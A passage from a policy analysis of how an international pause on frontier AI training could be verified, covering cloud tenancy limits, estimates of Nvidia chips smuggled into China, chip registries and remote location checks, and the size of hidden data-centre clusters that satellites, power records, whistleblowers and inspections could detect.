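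The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the department had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

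The 750-chip limit would be too high for some pauses. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 180 days, nearly five times the level at which the MIRI draft's prohibition begins. The limit would be strict enough for a pause aimed only at frontier runs, since one tenancy of that size could supply only about 1% of the compute for a run like Grok 4's.

### One user behind several customers

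Identity checks are weak against a user who rents through several companies at several providers. To rent 80,000 H100s while keeping every tenancy below 750, such a user would need at least 107 tenancies, and each provider would see one unremarkable customer.

If the user splits up the chips, they would need at least 320 tenancies at the threefold scattering penalty used earlier. Each extra front company also needs directors, bank accounts and contracts, any of which could expose its link to the user.

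Providers could make those links easier to find by pooling their reports. A central body with every provider's customer records could search them for shared owners, directors, addresses and sources of money, then add up the chips that linked customers rent. The Straits Times used this type of information to trace Apex to Alibaba. Apex's records named its parent companies, its registered address was in a building that Alibaba leases, and one of its directors was also a director of Alibaba's cloud business in Singapore.

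The November rule already adds together all the computing that restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across linked data centres that share resources and workloads. But two unrelated providers might not know that their customers were working together, so a central body would still have to compare their records.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress announced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports would probably miss a user whose tenancies all looked normal, because no provider would suspect anything. Pooling reports across providers would work better if they had to report every tenancy above a low threshold, even if it seemed innocent.

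Many of the matches would be lawful. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Anthropic has used Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Inspectors could reasonably ask all such customers to declare their tenancies with every provider, then focus on undeclared links.

### Tenants and providers during a pause

A pause would leave fewer tenants to check. If 1% of the end-2025 chip stock, or 200,000 H100e, stayed in permitted use, at most 266 tenants could have 750 H100e or more each. Inspectors could question all of them and trace their owners. The maximum would be about 2,700 tenants if 10% of the stock stayed in permitted use, and about 13,000 if half did. The actual numbers would be lower because some tenants are very large. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its sole or main user.

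A pause agreement could also ban subletting or require resellers to name the final user of every chip. Both measures would be more practical with a few hundred tenants than with the whole cloud industry.

None of this helps much if the cloud provider is complicit. A government that wanted to break a pause might own the provider or be able to give it orders. The provider could then record a false tenant or describe forbidden training as its own permitted work. Pooling records would not correct this, because the central body would receive the false record along with the true ones.

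Inspectors would then need records from outside the provider. The Commerce Department turned to Nvidia's sales records before it inspected Megaspeed. Lenders, company registers and electricity suppliers could provide further checks. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But a government could falsify or withhold many of these records within its borders, and the Megaspeed inspection took place with Singapore's cooperation.

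If the government, provider and tenant colluded, customer records would be almost worthless as evidence. Inspectors would have to rely on replay and physical measurements, which can reveal forbidden training without identifying who ordered it.

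## The record of AI chips that left legal channels

Chip smuggling into China is the closest evidence of how many undeclared chips could go missing during a pause. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

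### Two ways to estimate the number of smuggled chips

The 3% hidden share used earlier comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 study. The study's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. If the true figure were 1.6 million, the top of the study's 90% interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch made two estimates of the total, one from chips taken out of legal supply chains and one from chips passed on to users in China. The supply-side estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) were smuggled or disappeared. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The result is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

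The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch assumed 38–150 sellers for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the total to 144,000. The full simulation, which also covers 2025 and allows for a few very large sellers, gives 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

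The two results overlap, which is some reassurance that neither is far off, but both rely partly on the same news investigations. Epoch combined them by averaging the simulated values, which made the final interval narrower than either original. If the two methods share errors, that interval is too narrow.

### The assumed detection rate

The supply-side estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that journalists and authorities have discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% for this share and a range of 10–80%, although a note to the study gives 10–60%. Epoch based the median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects smugglers to be easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

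About 130,000 H100e have come to light, after discounting doubtful allegations, which corresponds to a total of 530,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%. The total would be 1.3 million H100e if the rate were 10%, and only about 165,000 if it were 80%. These two figures are nearly as far apart as the ends of the supply-side interval. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, since that would require knowing how much smuggling remains undiscovered.

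The two largest discovered cases, which involve the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the alleged H100e. If neither had become public, Epoch would have had only about 30,000 H100e of alleged smuggling in its data, and the same method would have given a far lower total.

### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch's interval. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure, counted each chip as one H100e, and added its own simulation for 2025.

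| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (20,000–800,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is nearly 50% larger than ChinaTalk's in H100e, but only about 25% larger in number of chips. Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

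The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, after news of the Super Micro case.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China without a licence. They were a co-founder of Super Micro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which then went to China.

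Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price in Epoch's figures for the case, that would be about 29,000 H100e, more than a third of the hardware needed for a 180-day training run of Grok 4's size.

The size of the South-East Asian company's orders was a possible warning sign. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, claims that the company could not have stored or used all the servers it was ordering. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public. It also inspected servers that were supposedly in storage. The indictment alleges that the real servers had already gone to China and that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, had helped to stage non-working substitutes with the originals' serial labels. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

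Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and that the sales manager remains a fugitive. The charges against Liaw and the sales manager are still unproven. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before it became public.

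### Megaspeed's missing chips

The public evidence that Megaspeed's chips were smuggled began with a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, were unaccounted for.

Such a gap does not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Thailand, Indonesia, the United States and Australia, and some chips may have been in storage or transit. Epoch AI's simulation therefore uses a range of zero to 50,000 smuggled chips. Megaspeed says that checks by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no illicit transfers. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, the company has hired an American law firm to carry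 out a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade, according to the joint statement published by the Department of Justice. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month of the on-site inspection. The statement does not include the number of chips the inspectors found.

Other governments are now looking for the chips. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Singapore suspects servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysian customs officers are checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix later left the country. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import them, and Malaysia has required a permit to send such chips abroad only since July 2025, so investigators have no permit records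 for earlier shipments.

Some of the remaining chips may soon move as well. DayOne, a data-centre operator, is ending Speedmatrix's lease on 18 megawatts of capacity, and another landlord removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. Eighteen megawatts would supply about 12,000 H100s at the same power per chip as xAI's Colossus. The power capacity in a lease like this gives inspectors an upper limit on how many chips a site could run, but inspectors will need a new count after every move.

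### From export controls to a pause

US export controls bind those who ship chips to China, but selling the smuggled chips inside China is legal. Owners there have not had to report them to an international body, as they would under a pause, and sellers could advertise openly enough for journalists to count them. If the Chinese government hid smuggled chips during a pause instead of declaring them, the open market would probably disappear, along with the evidence for the resale estimate.

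The 25% detection rate therefore does not apply to a pause. Inspectors with access to company records and data centres might find a larger share, while a government that protected the owners could make detection harder. The rate also includes cases, such as Super Micro's, that became known long after a 180-day training run would have finished.

Epoch's median estimate for 2025 works out to 40,000 smuggled H100e a month. At that rate, smugglers would have needed two months to bring in enough chips for a training run of Grok 4's size. A pause could close off most of that flow by halting chip production or registering every new chip at the factory, which would leave less for a party that began collecting chips late.

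Chips already in China would be harder to collect if they were spread among many owners. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 250 per order, 80,000 H100s would be 320 orders. A state could pool them, but it would have to involve many firms, any of which might expose the project.

Payments can also reveal a buyer. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes what prosecutors called the first conviction in an AI chip smuggling case. The Texas company Hao Global had almost no assets but received more than $50 million from companies and people with links to China. Investigators seized some of the chips before they left the United States, but Epoch counts 1,776 that probably reached China.

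### Reconciling sales with chips on site

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. The supply chain has few manufacturers, whereas a violator could spread training across many sites. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are and then keep them under observation.

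For chips sold before the registry opened, inspectors would have to work backwards from the makers' sales records, asking each buyer where its chips are now and who bought any it has resold. They could then calculate how many are missing:

unaccounted chips = chips bought or made − chips counted on site − confirmed resales − confirmed scrap

For Megaspeed, the two published figures, with no confirmed resales or scrap, give a result of 50,000. The same calculation for the whole world would need very accurate records, because a training run of Grok 4's size needs only 0.4% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. In April, Epoch AI (2026) removed a million H100e from its ownership data, which was about 5% of the total and more than its median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

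Estimates for a single company can be further off. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports on a Guardian investigation that found, according to internal documents, that Microsoft had 2.2 million AI chips in operation, half as many as experts had forecast. Inspectors with access to purchase records and sites should make much more accurate estimates than outside analysts, but they would still have to resolve many innocent discrepancies before they could treat a gap of 0.4% as suspicious.

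Records of new sales should improve. MeriTalk reports that the US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The rule will not provide a record of the path taken by chips that arrived earlier.

### Serial numbers and site inspections

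Once inspectors find a server, its serial number lets them link it to its original sale. After news reports that servers with Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched their serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. The match gave investigators a first buyer to question, but Gigabyte had not established how the servers reached China.

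Inspectors can also check a random sample of registered chips to confirm that each is where it should be. If 0.4% of registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 750 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. A false label could defeat a purely visual check, as the Super Micro allegations illustrate, so inspectors should also have each sampled server run a calculation that a non-working substitute could not perform.

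Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments gave them access, and could install cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. Cost is a greater obstacle in ordinary export enforcement. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends reserving site visits for high-risk exports because they take so much labour. The US export-control agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

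Video inspections would be cheaper. An auditor would direct someone on site to walk through the building with a camera and show particular racks. The operator could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI, so video would be better suited to following up small anomalies than to clearing a suspect site of wrongdoing.

### Checking location from a distance

A registered chip can also help confirm its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

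A slow reply is harder to interpret, because either distance or a congested network could cause it. Chips in transit or storage may not reply at all. Avellar therefore suggests using these checks to flag anomalies, which inspectors can investigate by video or in person. The method relies on functions that existing chips have, and Avellar includes it among those that could be in use within about a year.

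It would be less reliable against a state. If an operator extracted a chip's secret key, another device could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem and consider better tamper protection necessary, either in newly made chips or in a second processor attached to existing ones. Either option would take longer to introduce, and inspectors would need access to every older chip to attach the second processor.

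| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sales with site counts | In use for single companies | Errors in the records; chips with no sales record |
| Serial-number checks | In use, with physical access | False labels; unknown path from the first buyer |
| On-site inspection | Available now | Labour and access |
| Video inspection | About a year | Staged or generated footage |
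| Location checks by reply time | About a year | Chips in storage; extracted keys |
| Tamper-resistant location hardware | Needs further development | The large stock of existing chips |

All of these methods except the comparison of sales with site counts start from a chip that someone has registered or found. They cannot reveal a chip missing from both the sales records and the register. Inspectors would have to find that chip another way, for example by detecting the power it uses once it is running.

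### Scrapped chips

Some registered chips will fail during a pause, and their owners will want to remove them from the register. If inspectors accepted reports of failed chips without checking, a violator could declare working chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site.

An agreement could require owners to keep failed chips in sealed storage until an inspector had matched the serial numbers, confirmed that the chips were genuine and watched their destruction. Chips that failed before the pause are harder to account for, because the owner may have no proof that they failed. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute does not subtract burnt-out chips, so some of the chips it counts may no longer work. Inspectors would find those chips missing even if nobody had hidden them.

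Chip failures would also shrink a hidden cluster. Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. Over a pause of many years, a violator might need a growing reserve of spare chips to keep the cluster running.

### Chips without a foreign sales record

Inspectors could not use Nvidia's sales to check the declared total of chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. The 90% interval runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million, and its width of 540,000 is nearly as large as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Part of the uncertainty is about the chips' speed rather than their number. ChinaTalk derived most of the figures from company reports and left out the smallest manufacturers.

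If China failed to declare 9% of those 904,000 H100e, it could hide enough chips for a training run of Grok 4's size without smuggling any. Inspectors would need to count chips as they left the factory and compare the totals with the silicon wafers and memory used to make the chips. For chips made before the pause, they would depend on production records that the manufacturer or the government could have altered.

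American companies such as Google and Amazon present a similar difficulty, because they design AI chips mainly for their own data centres and many are never sold to outside customers. Inspectors could instead ask the factories that make these chips for their delivery records. Scher and Thiergart's approach includes monitoring chip factories, but the host governments would have to consent, and no international body yet has the right to inspect the factories for this purpose.

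## Estimates of how large a hidden cluster could stay unnoticed

Inspectors can still find chips that are missing from both the sales records and the register if the chips run in a large enough cluster, because the cluster draws power, releases heat, occupies a building, and needs equipment and staff. These signs are weaker for smaller clusters, and a few researchers have estimated the size below which inspectors would probably miss one.

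### Power and heat

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. The larger figure works out to 1.5 kW per chip, the same as at xAI's Colossus. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s would need 15 MW, or 13 MW using Scher and Thiergart's slightly lower figure per chip.

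A load of 15 MW is ordinary for industry and less than the 18 MW that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary leased from one landlord. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The table combines the 1.5 kW assumption with the paper's comparisons for smaller clusters.

| Cluster | Site power | Ordinary sites with a similar steady load | Cooling equipment visible outside |
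|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 15 MW | Factories such as paper mills and chemical plants; large hospital and university campuses | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.5 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Air-cooled chillers like those on offices and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.15 MW | Mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

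A data centre draws power at nearly the same rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity companies could search their records for this pattern, but many factories and cold stores would match it too. The search would also depend on the companies' cooperation, and a site that generated its own power would not appear in their records.

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment has to grow with its power use. Satellite images can show the equipment, and infrared images can show some of the heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images from orbit reveal when a data centre starts operating. SatVu sells such images, and its claim is about monitoring sites the customer already knows about, which is easier than searching a country for an unknown one.

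Power use and heat can show how many megawatts a site draws, but newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google site runs 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each, excluding cooling. It projects that the site will run 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would draw about 4.4 MW before cooling. The largest cluster that could stay unnoticed, measured in H100e, will therefore grow as chips improve, even if satellites and power records reveal just as much as before.

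### Construction, suppliers and staff

A large new data centre is easiest to spot during construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use satellite images to date each stage of the work, starting with land clearing, and to recognise the finished site by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that a resolution of 50 centimetres is enough to identify these features. It focuses on data centres of at least 50–100 MW, or about 33,000–67,000 H100s, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and show no clear signs.

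The Federation of American Scientists also cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. This matters less in a search for undeclared sites, where the images only have to give inspectors a reason to visit, than in a check on declared ones.

Public searches have so far located only a small part of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million H100e in its data. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so governments could certainly find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing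 capacity. Such sites can go unnoticed even though most of their owners are not trying to hide them.

Underground sites would be harder to identify. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground facilities. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery only if they are near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

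Teague and colleagues examined whether a cluster could be hidden on the seabed. They think satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. But its construction would be conspicuous because few countries or ships could do the work. Only 14–17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20–30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

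Suppliers' records could also help inspectors find a site on land. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, and that records of their sale could reveal an unknown customer. For example, a reference design cited by Teague and colleagues connects 8,192 chips with 292 large network switches, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might need about 350. Inspectors would find these records harder to get if the suppliers answer to the government under suspicion.

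A training cluster also needs technicians. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly five a day. Some would need only a software restart, but Teague and colleagues say common network faults require someone to unplug and reseat a part or clean a fibre. The project would therefore need people on site throughout the run, in addition to those who designed the model and prepared its data.

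### The limit of about 10,000 H100e

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that the first two remain manageable even as violations require less computing power, because inspectors can monitor each known chip and new ones come from a few factories. But they say finding hidden capacity becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100e, even if nobody is deliberately concealing it.

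That figure rests mainly on one test of satellite images. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres from above. It identified every one in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten convert 10 MW to 10,000 H100e at about 1 kW per chip. At the 1.5 kW per chip used above, 10 MW would power about 6,700 H100s.

The paper attributes this result to cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size. A cluster of 1,000 chips has no such mismatch, because it can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on ordinary buildings. A cluster of 100 chips would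 fit into a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten rate each measure at four facility sizes. The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody is trying to hide.

| Measure | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No permission from the other state |
| Aerial images | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to airspace |
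| Power monitoring | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Cooperation from electricity companies |

All three measures only partly work against an actively concealed cluster of 100,000 H100e, and they fail at 10,000 or below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A state that broke a pause would presumably try to hide its cluster, so this range is more relevant than the 10,000 figure.

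They also offer a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. But this bound assumes that the known owners declare all their chips, and any they left out could add to the million.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable facility, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The test also does not show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. Inspectors would have to follow up every false match.

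The paper's online summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100e. However, a violator willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s would deliver about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days, an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in four years.

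Whether a cluster of this size matters also depends on the agreement's limit on training runs, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set very different limits. The cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. It would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button". Two others, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the cluster nearly eight years. Satellites that reliably found every larger cluster would do much to enforce a 10²⁷ FLOP limit, but a violator could break the MIRI limit with a cluster far too small for them to identify.

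One reader of the summary objected that a pause that permits inference would make monitoring harder, since monitors would have to sort through lawful activity. This is a serious problem for power monitoring, because hidden and lawful clusters can have the same steady load. For large data centres, a complete register would remove much of the difficulty. Inspectors could compare every site in the satellite images with the register and visit any that were missing.

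### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The 0.1% of world compute mentioned earlier is the optimistic end of an 80% interval that extends to 1.4%. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100e. A reader quoted these figures from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects in a comment on the project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research that accompanied the scenario.

The estimate assumes that China begins to set chips aside a year before the agreement, that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently, and that China's effort is also competent. The interval is for the share of the world's AI compute that China could have when the agreement starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reply in the same discussion adds that the 1.5 million figure does not account for later detection. The number of chips still hidden a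 few years into a pause could therefore be lower.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that most AI chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of chip designers and factories. It says that locating data centres and tracing sales would together account for 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% unaccounted for.

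This estimate is a judgement, and nobody has tested the policies it assumes. The AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

A violator could do much more at the top of the interval than at the bottom. With the end-2025 stock, 0.1% is the 20,000-chip pool considered earlier, while 1.4% is 280,000 H100e, enough for three 180-day runs of Grok 4's size at once. The scenario assumes a much larger stock by the start of 2029, about 200 million H100e, so the same percentages would be 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e.

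The AI Futures Project's estimates are higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's because they cover all the chips that a state could withhold, wherever it keeps them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large one facility could be before inspectors would notice it. Both could be right if a state spread 280,000 undeclared chips across 28 facilities of 10,000 each. The total might be even larger if some chips were in storage and drew no power.

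### The chance of exposure over time

A hidden cluster has to escape notice for as long as it exists. If the chance of exposure is the same each year, h, the probability that the project stays hidden for T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

| Time | h = 20% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 90% | 71% |
| 2 years | 64% | 25% |
| 5 years | 33% | 3% |

Both values of h are illustrative, and there appears to be no published estimate based on hidden AI clusters. The real chance of detection would also vary over time. It would probably be highest during construction, when satellites can observe the work and suppliers are making deliveries, and might rise again whenever staff left or the site needed new equipment.

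The formula implies that a smaller cluster has more time to be discovered, because it must run for longer. A training run of Grok 4's size needs 80,000 H100s for 180 days or 20,000 for two years. If the larger cluster had a 20% chance of exposure each year, it would have about a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed. The smaller one would match that only if its yearly chance of exposure were about 5% or less. If preparing either site took another year, during which it could also be exposed, the smaller cluster's yearly chance would have to be about 10% or less. Using a quarter of the chips therefore helps the violator only if it makes the site much harder to find.

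Even a low yearly chance of detection becomes substantial over a pause of a decade or more. At 5% a year, a project would have about a 40% chance of being detected within ten years. But late discovery is of little use if the project has already finished a dangerous model, so inspectors need a high chance of exposing it in the first year or two.

### Whistleblowers, intelligence and challenge inspections

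People who know about a project can expose it however little power it uses. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protections for whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. Two would also monitor where AI researchers work, which might show that a group of specialists had left public jobs without explanation. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence from spies, leaks and interviews could be in use within a year.

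The yearly chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each of 100 people independently had a 0.1% chance of informing in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 10%. With 500 people it would be about 39%. These figures are also illustrative. In practice, a technician might not know that the site was undeclared, and a government could choose loyal staff and threaten severe punishment. The agreement's protections would do little for an informant who could not safely leave the country.

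Whistleblowers may be even more useful against diversion. Satellite images can show that a declared data centre is running, but not that its operator has reported a training job as inference. An engineer working on the job may know this. The United Nations brief on AI verification lists protections that would let employees credibly attest to their employers' claims about AI development. Employees of private cloud companies in open societies would probably be easier to reach than those at a secret state site.

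Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources and intercept communications. A training cluster's heaviest traffic stays inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect a careful operator could remove most of the weak signals in its outside connections. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the US Central Intelligence Agency, argues that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. It also says that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, so recruiting those sources may become harder.

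A tip or a suspicious image rarely proves a violation, but a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, could establish whether the site contains unreported chips. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten classify them as a way to check monitored facilities, where a surprise visit could catch an operator running forbidden work. Baker and colleagues would also use them to search for hidden clusters, especially together with satellite images. They suggest comparing data centres with their design plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to find rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

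The number of possible sites limits how much inspections can do alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An inspectorate making 500 visits a year could reach every site above 10 MW within three years, but would need 20 to 60 years to reach every site above 0.1 MW. Neither count includes factories and other buildings that might conceal a cluster. Inspectors looking for small sites would therefore need tips or purchase records to know where to go.

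### Many small sites

Researchers disagree about whether splitting a covert run among many small sites would make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that each site has weaker physical signs, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Baker and colleagues agree that scattering makes satellite imagery and similar methods less effective. But they think whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks on chips could still work, because neither depends on a site's size.

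Scattering chips across many small sites lowers the overall risk of exposure only if the sites' smaller size removes more risk than their greater number adds. With the threefold hardware penalty used earlier, a violator who scattered the work of 10,000 chips would need 30,000 chips, or 30 sites of 1,000 each. If each site had a 2% yearly chance of exposure, independently of the others, inspectors would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one in a year. For the 30 sites together to be safer than a single site with a 20% chance of exposure, each would have to stay below about 0.7%.

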